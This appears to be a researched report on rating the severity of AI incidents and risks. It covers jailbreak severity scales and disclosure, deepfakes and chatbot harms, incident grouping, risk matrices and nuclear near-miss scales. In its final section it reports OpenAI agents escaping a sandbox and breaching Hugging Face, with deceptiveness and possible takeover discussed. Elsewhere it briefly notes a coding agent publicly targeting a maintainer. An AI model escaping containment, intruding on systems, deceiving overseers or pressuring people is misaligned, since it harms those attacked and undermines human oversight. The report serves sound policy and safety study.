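Three of these overlap with Anthropic's axes. Universality is broader than Anthropic's breadth, because a jailbreak that helps with both cyberattacks and biological weapons would rank above one that helps only with cyberattacks. Depth is new, and it seems to matter because an agent that stays jailbroken through a long task can do much more damage than a chatbot that gives one forbidden answer. In the Fable 5 tests, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, then extended it to longer work by agents within days.

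CNAS doesn't assign or add up points, so it avoids the arithmetic problem. But an assessor still has to decide how to weigh a deep, narrow jailbreak against a shallow, universal one. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to assess severity after receiving reports of jailbreaks, reproducing them and testing them on other companies' models. The government would then choose a response based on the severity, from asking for a patch to cutting off public access.

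In June, this would have let government testers run an experiment like the one Mowshowitz suggested and give Anthropic written findings to answer instead of verbal evidence. They could also have compared models from several companies, whereas a single developer has only outside access to its competitors' models.

It might not have produced agreement. The NSA reportedly concluded that Fable 5's safeguards could be disabled, while CAISI, by Anthropic's account, thought they were extraordinarily strong. Both could be right, since a strong safeguard can still fail against a determined attacker, but the two findings could justify different responses. Anthropic might also have doubted the government's neutrality, because the company was then suing the Pentagon over the use of its models in autonomous weapons, and CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order.

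A severity rating would also need a threshold for action. WIRED reported that officials wanted Fable 5 to return only if nobody could bypass its safeguards. That same month, according to Resilient Cyber, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. If any jailbreak is grounds for a shutdown, whether it is rated CJS-1 or CJS-4 makes no difference to the decision.

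### The Frontier Model Forum's scale

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own scale. Ferreira describes it as a CVSS-style rating that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope, and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), listed six member firms in testimony to Congress: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them had already been working on Anthropic's draft, so the main benefit of moving to the Forum is that OpenAI and Meta also have a say.

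A common scale would make it harder for companies to choose the definitions that suit them. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it rates will have trouble winning trust, and would prefer a body such as OWASP to run it. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project and so has some stake in the suggestion, but the worry is reasonable. The conflicting CVSS scores from vendors and NIST showed that who owns a scale matters less than who decides individual scores.

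### When a company rates an outsider's report too low

Amazon could bypass Anthropic because Amazon's CEO could reach White House officials by phone. Most people who find jailbreaks are independent researchers without that access. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies grade these researchers' reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and that a finding one company treats as top severity might barely interest another. Even FAR.AI, a non-profit run by Gleave that tests models for several developers before release, finds that companies dispute its severity ratings and decide alone when to fix problems.

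Some reports get no severity rating. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason, because a written record of a known danger could later help prove negligence.

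A researcher who thinks a rating is too low has a few options, none of them very good:

- Argue with the company. No independent body hears appeals.
- Warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly allows this, but its programme for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons, like OpenAI's, requires a confidentiality agreement that may forbid it.
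- Send the report to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws between rival companies since 1988. A free tool called FLARE-AI, released by university researchers in July 2026, sends AI reports there, though AI companies don't have to cooperate.
- Publish the technique. This gets attention, but it also gives the technique to criminals before anyone has fixed it.

Anthropic's scale makes publishing a jailbreak more tempting than it should be. A jailbreak's discoverability score is zero if a trusted reporter keeps it secret and the maximum if the reporter posts it online. A researcher who feels ignored can therefore raise the official severity by publishing the jailbreak, which is the most dangerous option available.

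An appeals process would give researchers a safer way to challenge a rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent expert should be able to regrade a report using the company's published criteria. The company could overrule the expert only if its leadership approved, and would have to include the decision in its public statistics. The company would keep the final say, but the public could see if it habitually gave low ratings. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, notify every affected company and set a deadline for publication.

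*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) makes a similar proposal for AI flaws in general. Companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, and a coordination centre would pass reports to everyone who might need to act. Researchers would use a standard form and, for bad outputs, include statistics on how often they occur.

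Neither Anthropic's scale nor CNAS's axes would rate the dosage failure, because it involved no jailbreak. A pharmacist who noticed the errors would do better with Longpre and Appel's proposed form. But a frequency of 1 in 100,000 might reassure anyone who didn't know that the assistant answers 2 million such questions a week.

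## How are slow and widely spread harms rated?

Most severity scales were designed for single events, such as a crash or a data leak. If a chatbot slightly harms each of a million people, a rater who scores each conversation separately will give a million low ratings, none of which will lead to action.

Gomez and colleagues call a slow, widely spread harm a standing condition. It continues at a low level across a large population, with no clear start or end and no single incident for a rater to isolate. It differs from a hazard because the harm is already happening. One example, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, is people losing work to AI.

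### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues wrote their own rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then tried them on ten documented cases. They borrowed from public health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety, and settled on eight criteria:

1. Causation: did an AI system contribute to the incident?
2. Scope: does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
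3. Immediate escalation: did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, nobody waits for harm.
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the rater assesses them as a group.
5. Harm: does the harm fit a recognised category, and is it at level 4 or 5 on the MIT scale?
6. Spread: does containing the incident require several countries?
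7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems share?

"Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" that no international response is necessary.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
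| Grok users made sexual deepfakes of real people, including children | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm, with reports of hospital stays and deaths | Escalate |
| An AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI | Discard |
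| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence used AI to mass-produce fake news | Escalate |
| A network of more than 280 websites planted Kremlin-aligned disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The criteria worked well for sudden, serious events in which AI had an obvious role, such as the spying campaign, but much less well for slow harms. The team that designed the criteria also applied them, and it acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. Ten cases are enough to show how a rule can miss incidents, but too few to estimate how many it would miss.

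### Four reasons for missed harms

Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead to under-detection, in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 among other frameworks:

1. The rule waits for confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. The World Health Organization's rules, by contrast, make countries report any case of smallpox.
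2. The rule assesses each incident alone. SB 53 refers to a "single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together.
3. The threshold uses legal terms that a developer cannot measure in its own data, such as a breach of fundamental rights obligations.
4. The rule expects a discrete event, so a standing condition never fits.

Rewriting the triggers would not be enough, in their view, because triggers depend on definitions, which depend on data. A regulator can't set a limit on emotional dependence, for instance, until people agree on what it is and someone measures it. AI companies hold most of the data and have the least reason to report what they find.

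### Sexual deepfakes made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Thousands of users did so without coordinating, and at the peak they made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 images showed sexual abuse of children.

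Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission started its own investigation. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December. An investigation shows only that a regulator suspects a breach worth pursuing, not how severe it rates the harm. The ban is better evidence that officials considered the harm severe.

Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on the MIT scale. When they compared the whole episode with the scale's written descriptions, it also stayed at 3 in every category. Level 4 means mass casualties for physical harm, and identifiable data on more than a million people for privacy. Even at the peak rate, users would have needed six days to make a million images, and many images could show the same person. The main harm was to the victims' dignity, which the scale had no description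 for.

### Psychological harm from chatbots

The chatbot case involves several companies' products. Reports of deaths would put physical harm at level 3, which covers 1 to 99 casualties, but distress and emotional dependence did not match any level. Like the deepfakes, the case got a 3 in several categories, but this did not raise it to a 4. The MIT tracker's newer categories for psychological harm and child sexual exploitation should at least make such harm easier to record.

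The study is not entirely consistent about these two cases. It reports that both passed the severity test once the criteria allowed raters to group incidents, but that test requires level 4. The team probably judged each group severe as a whole, although the scale's wording did not support that rating. This strengthens the complaint about the scale, but it also means the two escalations depended on the team's judgement.

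### Where the two best-known figures come from

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. Some people are in both groups, so the combined share is between 0.15% and 0.22%. To show the size of the chatbot problem, Gomez and colleagues cite the 0.07% figure, or around 500,000 people, but they attribute to OpenAI the broader claim that it covers risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

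OpenAI does not give a number of people. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and the combined share is 1.2 to 1.8 million. By OpenAI's figures, 500,000 is therefore too low for the three problems together.

The number of people in real danger could still be much lower, because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. Suppose 100 people in a million are in crisis, and a detector finds all of them but also flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 1,100 people, of whom about 1,000 are not in crisis. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since people who are already unwell use it too.

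The other figure comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models rated how far each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, on a scale from none to severe. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 of these.

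These ratings measure potential harm. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound because people often don't return to tell a chatbot how things turned out. They examined each conversation separately, so they could not see one person's dependence grow over months.

Gomez and colleagues add that the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the evidence for this increase is much weaker than the evidence that the harm exists. The trend comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate with a thumbs up or down, and it combines moderate and severe cases. Sharma and colleagues are unsure of the cause. New models may have contributed, but different people may also have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss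 personal problems.

### Grouping incidents with a shared cause

The EU already has a rule for adding up small failures in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes banks and other financial firms report major computer incidents, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds:

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of average daily transactions |
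| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, a likely loss of clients that matters to the business, or a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a critical service |
| Geography | An impact in at least two EU countries |
| Data | A loss that harms the firm's business or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
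| Cost | More than €100,000 |

An incident is major if it affects a critical service and meets two of these thresholds. A malicious break-in that could lead to data loss counts by itself. Smaller incidents count together as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and would together meet the test. All but the smallest firms must check for such groups every month.

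Suppose a bank with 2 million clients in one country has five one-hour outages in four months, all from the same bug. Each outage affects 30,000 different clients and costs €25,000, so none is large enough to report on its own. Together they affect 150,000 clients and cost €125,000, so the bank must report them as one major incident. A similar EU rule for cloud and data centre providers, reproduced by Springlex (2024), groups incidents only if their combined financial loss is large enough.

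Grouping would suit the Grok deepfakes, because one tool with weak safeguards produced them all. It is harder to apply to psychological harm from several companies' chatbots, partly because no company can see its competitors' cases. Gomez and colleagues allow the shared cause to be a technical factor, a capability or something in the context, with a different time window for each. But a broad cause such as "people confide in chatbots" could group almost every case, while a narrow one such as a specific model version might split a real pattern into pieces too small to report.

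The AI Act has a related idea, the "widespread infringement". According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), a single operator can commit one by carrying on an unlawful practice in at least three EU countries at once, if the practice harms people's collective interests. A chatbot that harms many people slightly without breaking the law would not qualify.

### Adding across kinds of harm

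A scale could also combine harm across several categories. For example, level 3 in three categories could count as level 4 overall. Such a rule would avoid adding the ratings, which would treat ordinal levels as amounts. Both the deepfakes and the chatbot case might qualify under such a rule.

Overlapping categories make such a rule difficult. A sexual image of a child could count as psychological harm, a privacy breach, a rights violation and child exploitation. Some of those are separate injuries, and others are different names for the same one. The rule's result would also depend on how finely the designers had divided harm. When the MIT tracker went from ten categories to thirteen, the rule would have raised some incidents' ratings although the harm had not changed.

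Gomez and colleagues also suggest raising the severity when the victims are especially vulnerable. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion is more dangerous to somebody with psychosis than to a novelist trying out a plot. Some developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but don't use this information when they rate incidents.

### Watching for a change in the rate

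An ongoing condition that harms people worldwide always meets a test for cross-border harm. An alarm triggered by that test would never stop, so people would learn to ignore it, but if officials switched it off, they would hear nothing about the condition.

Gomez and colleagues propose escalating when there is an abnormal change instead. Banks handle fraud this way. They expect some every month and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would first have to agree on what to count, because OpenAI's "possible signs" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap but differ. They would then need to measure it continuously and set limits. For example, a rise in possible signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.09% of 800 million users would mean 160,000 more people a week.

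A high but steady rate of harm never triggers a limit on change. If a company's chatbot was harmful from the start, its baseline would include that harm, and a slow enough rise could become part of the baseline too. Adding a fixed ceiling would help with both problems. The Bank of England's rules already work more like a ceiling, because they require firms to state the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable.

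The rate can also change because the measurement does. OpenAI warns that its methods are still developing and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. Somebody would have to run the old and new methods side by side for a while to avoid mistaking better detection for a sharp rise in cases.

Even a real rise would not prove that the chatbot caused it. Gomez and colleagues could not say, for a single conversation, whether the harm would have happened without the AI. A company can more easily measure what its model does. OpenAI estimated that an update in October 2025 cut undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. That is useful evidence about the replies, but it doesn't measure how many users got better.

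### Statistical tests on individual reports

People outside the companies could look for patterns in complaints. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a test that shows whether some group of people reports harm unusually often. It works as follows:

1. Define the groups, such as men aged 18 to 29, and find out what share of all users each one makes up.
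2. Choose a factor, called beta. If a group is 10% of users and beta is 2, the test looks for evidence that the group accounts for more than 20% of reports.
3. Update the evidence for every group each time a report arrives.
4. Flag a group when its evidence passes a threshold, which is stricter when there are more groups to test.

The most reliable version measures evidence by how much money an imaginary bettor would have. For the group that is 10% of users, the bettor starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. With a moderate stake, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group's true share of reports is 20%, the money has no tendency to grow, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If the group sends half of all reports, the money grows by about 12% per report.

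With 29 groups and an accepted false alarm risk of 10%, the test flags a group when its money reaches $290. In the example, that would take about 50 reports. In a fair game, the chance of a group ever reaching $290 is at most 1 in 290, however often anyone checks. The chance that any of the 29 groups reaches it is therefore at most 1 in 10. The real test also adjusts its stake as it goes.

Dai and colleagues applied the test to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With beta at 2, the betting version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, though the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They also simulated complaints about refused mortgages across 115 groups. With beta at 1.2, the test needed roughly 400 to 640 reports on average, and members of the first group it flagged were refused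 despite healthy finances at about 1.7 times the average rate. With beta at 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports.

A group can also be overrepresented because its members complain more readily. If the analyst assumes that no group over-reports by more than a certain factor, dividing beta by that factor gives a minimum for the group's real relative risk. A group flagged at a beta of 1.75 that over-reports by at most 25% has at least 1.4 times the average risk (1.75 ÷ 1.25). The analyst cannot check this assumption from the reports alone. In one simulation where people with worse finances complained more, a faster version of the test flagged groups whose real risk was only 5% above average.

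The test compares groups, so it would miss a harm that affects everyone equally. It also depends on victims knowing that something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that users who had adopted distorted beliefs gave their conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, which suggests that few of them would complain.

However, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, a follow-up from 2025, argues that reporting systems seem to have achieved little beyond the individual reports when nobody deliberately combined them.

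### Late discoveries and revised ratings

Reporting deadlines usually run from when a company learns of an incident, so they are hard to apply to a harm that has no date. OpenAI had published its estimate of possible psychosis and mania by October 2025, but a company could reasonably argue that seeing signs of illness in conversations is not the same as knowing that its model caused an incident. On that view, the reporting period might never begin. Sidhu and colleagues list deciding when an incident begins and ends among the field's open problems.

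DORA's rules handle late discovery better. A firm measures an incident's duration from when it occurred or, if that time is unknown, from when the firm detected it. If the firm later finds an earlier start in its logs, it must count from then. If it can't establish how many clients were affected, it must estimate the number rather than treat it as zero. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) on reporting calls for an initial notification, an intermediate report and a final report, which lets the firm correct its first assessment.

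It can be unclear when a harm ends, as well as when it begins. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (June 2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice might therefore have to send its four-weekly updates on an ongoing harm indefinitely.

Someone also has to be responsible for correcting a wrong rating. At the FDA, the agency's own evaluators do this. For the Grok deepfakes, it is much less clear who should. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its own service, and in one report X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, although she argues that the law covers Grok.

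Regulators can challenge such an assessment, but slowly. The Commission has not finished its investigation. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed its case as open in October, nine months after it began. That month, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and to complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### The 240 wrong answers as one incident

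All 240 wrong answers in the dosage failure came from the same fault within twelve weeks, so a rule like DORA's would count them as one incident. After four weeks, a monthly check would have had about 80 of them to group, but the company had not noticed the errors and so could not have grouped them.

If DORA applied and the assistant counted as a critical service, the failure would probably be classed as major. Very few users were affected, but according to the logs the fault lasted far longer than 24 hours, which meets one threshold. The failure would need to meet only one more, and a newspaper article, users in two EU countries or costs above €100,000 would each be enough. Injuries are not among the thresholds, because DORA was written with banks in mind.

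Grouping leaves physical harm at 2 on the MIT scale because nobody is known to have died. Monitoring the rate of wrong answers would not help if the monitoring began when the fault did, because the rate stayed at about 20 a week. The test from Dai and colleagues would have at most two injury reports to analyze.

Grouping would mainly help by giving the company one list of 240 people to trace. If one of the 238 turned out months later to have died of the overdose, the rating should rise to 3. The family and the doctor might never have known about the assistant, so the company itself would have to connect the death to the assistant, possibly after closing the case.

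## How are near misses and unlikely disasters rated?

In the dosage case, 238 people received a dangerous answer and came to no known harm. Whether these people count toward the failure's severity depends on how a scale treats probability.

Some scales leave out probability. The MIT tracker's direct ratings, for example, cover only harm that has happened. Others combine it with severity in a single rating. The FDA requires a "reasonable probability" of serious harm for a Class I recall, and Anthropic's Risk Report also takes probability into account when it rates a threat as "low". A reader can't tell from a "low" rating whether the harm would be mild or just unlikely.

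Raters can also judge severity and probability separately. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it estimates both for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. This keeps more information than a single combined score, but somebody still has to combine the two estimates to decide which risk to deal with first.

### Expected harm

The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths has an expected toll of 100 deaths, which is twice as bad as a certain loss of 50. A scale of realised harm reverses that order, because it gives the first its lowest rating until the disaster happens.

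Even a long record may not correct this. Suppose a thousand such hazards arise independently. Their combined expected toll is 100,000 deaths, but there is about a 90% chance that none of them leads to a disaster (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). In that case, an incident database would contain a thousand apparently harmless events.

Expected harm is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. If the real chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll falls to 10 deaths and the certain loss of 50 is worse. The two are equal at 1 in 20,000. Nobody can reliably tell these probabilities apart for a kind of AI disaster that has never happened. Some people would also save the 50 regardless, because those deaths are certain, while others would give extra weight to a disaster from which a society might never recover.

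### Risk matrices and Cox's proof

Organisations that lack exact numbers often use a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. Each cell has a priority. Here is a small invented matrix, which borrows its numbers of deaths from levels 3 and 4 of the MIT scale:

| | Unlikely (under 1%) | Possible (1 to 10%) | Likely (over 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial (1 to 99 deaths) | Low | Medium | High |
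| Severe (100 to 1 million deaths) | Medium | High | High |

A 20% chance of 2 deaths is High on this matrix, with an expected toll of 0.4 deaths. A 0.9% chance of 900,000 deaths is only Medium, although its expected toll is 8,100, about 20,000 times as large.

Changing the "severe but unlikely" cell to High would fix this example but create another wrong ranking. A one-in-a-billion chance of 100 deaths would then be rated High, while a 5% chance of 90 deaths, with an expected toll of 4.5 deaths, would stay at Medium.

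Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that the problem is general. He set a few modest requirements for a matrix with at least three priorities:

- Every risk with the top priority should be larger than every risk with the bottom one.
- A slight increase in a risk should not move it straight from the bottom priority to the top.
- Equal risks should get the same priority, as far as the grid allows.

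A matrix can meet Cox's requirements only if every cell in its lowest likelihood band has the bottom priority, however severe the harm, because that band extends down to zero and each of its cells therefore includes some negligible risks. A designer can add narrower bands for rarer events, but the lowest band will still extend down to zero. The designer must therefore either give the bottom priority to any disaster that is unlikely enough or accept a matrix that can rank a small risk above a large one.

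Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. He warned that matrices can be "worse than useless" when severe harms are rare and mild ones common, as is true of many AI failures.

The dosage failure is also hard to rate because its likelihood depends on the period chosen. If one wrong answer in 1,000 kills somebody, the chance of a death from any one question is tiny, so the failure is Low on the matrix above. But the assistant gives about 1,040 wrong answers a year, so the chance of at least one death in a year is about 65%, and the failure is High.

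Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends risk matrices as a way to get a group talking and produce timely results. He says the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating, although he accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. He also objects that critics often study a matrix without the information people put into it. He compares this to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which does not show how people use the drug in practice.

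This is a reasonable defence where numbers are lacking. Cox's proof compares a matrix with known frequencies and severities, and a team that had those could multiply them instead of using a matrix. But the team can have a good discussion without trusting the colour of the cell afterwards. Cox noted that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions, so their popularity is weak evidence that they do.

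### What 272 experts expected

People can also estimate probabilities directly, without putting them into bands. Saeri and colleagues asked for such estimates in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

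Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels described in the first section, from Negligible to Catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

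These were the five risks with the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe with no new precautions (95% interval) | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
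| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

The experts estimated that, without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Precautions lowered the mean severity rating of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points, but the estimated chance of a catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks and did not fall below 5% for any.

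These numbers are very high, but the top level also covers financial and political harm, so a "catastrophe" here need not kill anyone. The 21.5% is therefore not the chance of a million deaths, and multiplying the two would give a meaningless death toll. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after pilot testers objected that some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year.

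The percentages also can't be combined, because the risks are probably connected. A race between developers, for example, could make several of them worse at once. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but the study did not estimate this combined chance.

The experts' typical expectations clustered around "Substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the probability of a catastrophe. The intervals in the table do not show this disagreement because they measure the uncertainty of the average, not the spread of opinion. If half the experts had said 1% and the other half 42%, the average would still be 21.5%. The experts disagreed more about risks with no history to learn from, such as misaligned AI, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime.

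The averages may well be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and some had volunteered, so they may worry more than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35%, but one of them defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, so the definition could account for most of the gap between these forecasts and the participants' averages.

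### Near misses in nuclear power and aviation

The nuclear industry's International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) can rate an event in which nobody was hurt. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990. The scale runs from 0, for events with no safety significance, to 7, for major accidents such as Chernobyl. The European Nuclear Society describes each level as about ten times as severe as the one below.

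Raters score an event separately on its harm to people and the environment, its damage to the barriers that keep radiation inside a facility, and its effect on "defence in depth", the series of safeguards that should prevent an accident even if one of them fails. The highest of the three scores becomes the event's level.

Under the rules in IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009), the defence-in-depth rating depends on how bad the accident could have been and how many safeguards were still working. For many events outside operating power reactors, the basic rating is as follows:

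| Safeguards still working | Possible accident at level 5 to 7 | Possible accident at level 3 or 4 | Possible accident at level 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A rater can add a level for problems such as a poor safety culture, but a near miss can never rank above level 3. Nuclear Engineering International gives a 1989 fire at the Vandellòs nuclear plant in Spain as an example of level 3. The fire disabled safety systems but released no radioactive material.

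Counting safeguards is a practical substitute for estimating a probability. An engineer may not know whether the chance of a meltdown was 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000, but can usually find out which pumps were working.

However, the ceiling of 3 implies a probability of disaster. If each level is ten times as severe as the last, a level 7 accident is 10,000 times as bad as a level 3 event. Rating a near miss at 3 is therefore about right for its expected harm if it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a level 7 accident. With only one safeguard left, the chance could easily have been higher, and the rating would be too low. But the ceiling also prevents a frightening near miss from outranking an accident that killed people.

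The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is mainly for communication. The US nuclear regulator's *INES Rating Information and User's Manual* describes it as a tool for promptly telling the public how significant an event is. Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* adds that it is not for comparing the safety of plants or countries. In such a comparison, a plant that reports its near misses conscientiously could look more dangerous than one that hides them.

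In aviation, a near miss, such as two airliners almost colliding, can lead to a full investigation much like one after a crash. The international rules, in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, define a serious incident as one in which an accident was highly probable, so it differs from an accident only in the result. Investigators aim to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, because a pilot who expects punishment has good reason to keep quiet. AI companies have no equivalent duty to let outsiders investigate their near misses.

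### How people rated the Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 caused fairly little known harm (the section on legal thresholds describes the incident). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and found no tampering with its public models. Nobody was hurt, so the incident would get the lowest rating for physical harm on the MIT scale, and probably low ratings for most other kinds of harm.

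OpenAI took the Hugging Face incident much more seriously than that. Its first statement (OpenAI, 2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", and a week later the company said it had found nothing else of comparable severity or scale. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described it as a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Neither statement gives the incident a level on a published scale.

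Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His statement is about blame rather than severity, since an event can be severe even if nobody meant harm.

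The incident databases added little about the event's severity. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* gives a timeline and collects twelve reports, but gives no severity level. The OECD's monitor classified the event as an "AI incident" rather than a hazard because harm had occurred. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) says the attack disrupted critical infrastructure, which overstates the importance of a website for AI developers. An AI model wrote that explanation, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's entries as its official view.

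Outside groups mostly rated the incident by what it revealed about future incidents. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, called it a "clear warning shot" and expected more significant ones to follow. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, compared it with a deliberate attack by a foreign state. He told KQED, in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that people would probably call such an attack "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage".

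Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the agents' behaviour, gave the most alarming assessment. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her as writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She meant that one more jump of the same size in the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness might lead them to try to keep a hidden presence inside the company, not that a takeover was more than 50% likely.

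A bill introduced within days of OpenAI's disclosure would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, senators from both parties demanded information (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*). One of them, the Republican Josh Hawley, called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). At a hearing on 30 September, he asked why developers should not simply pay for the damage their systems cause.

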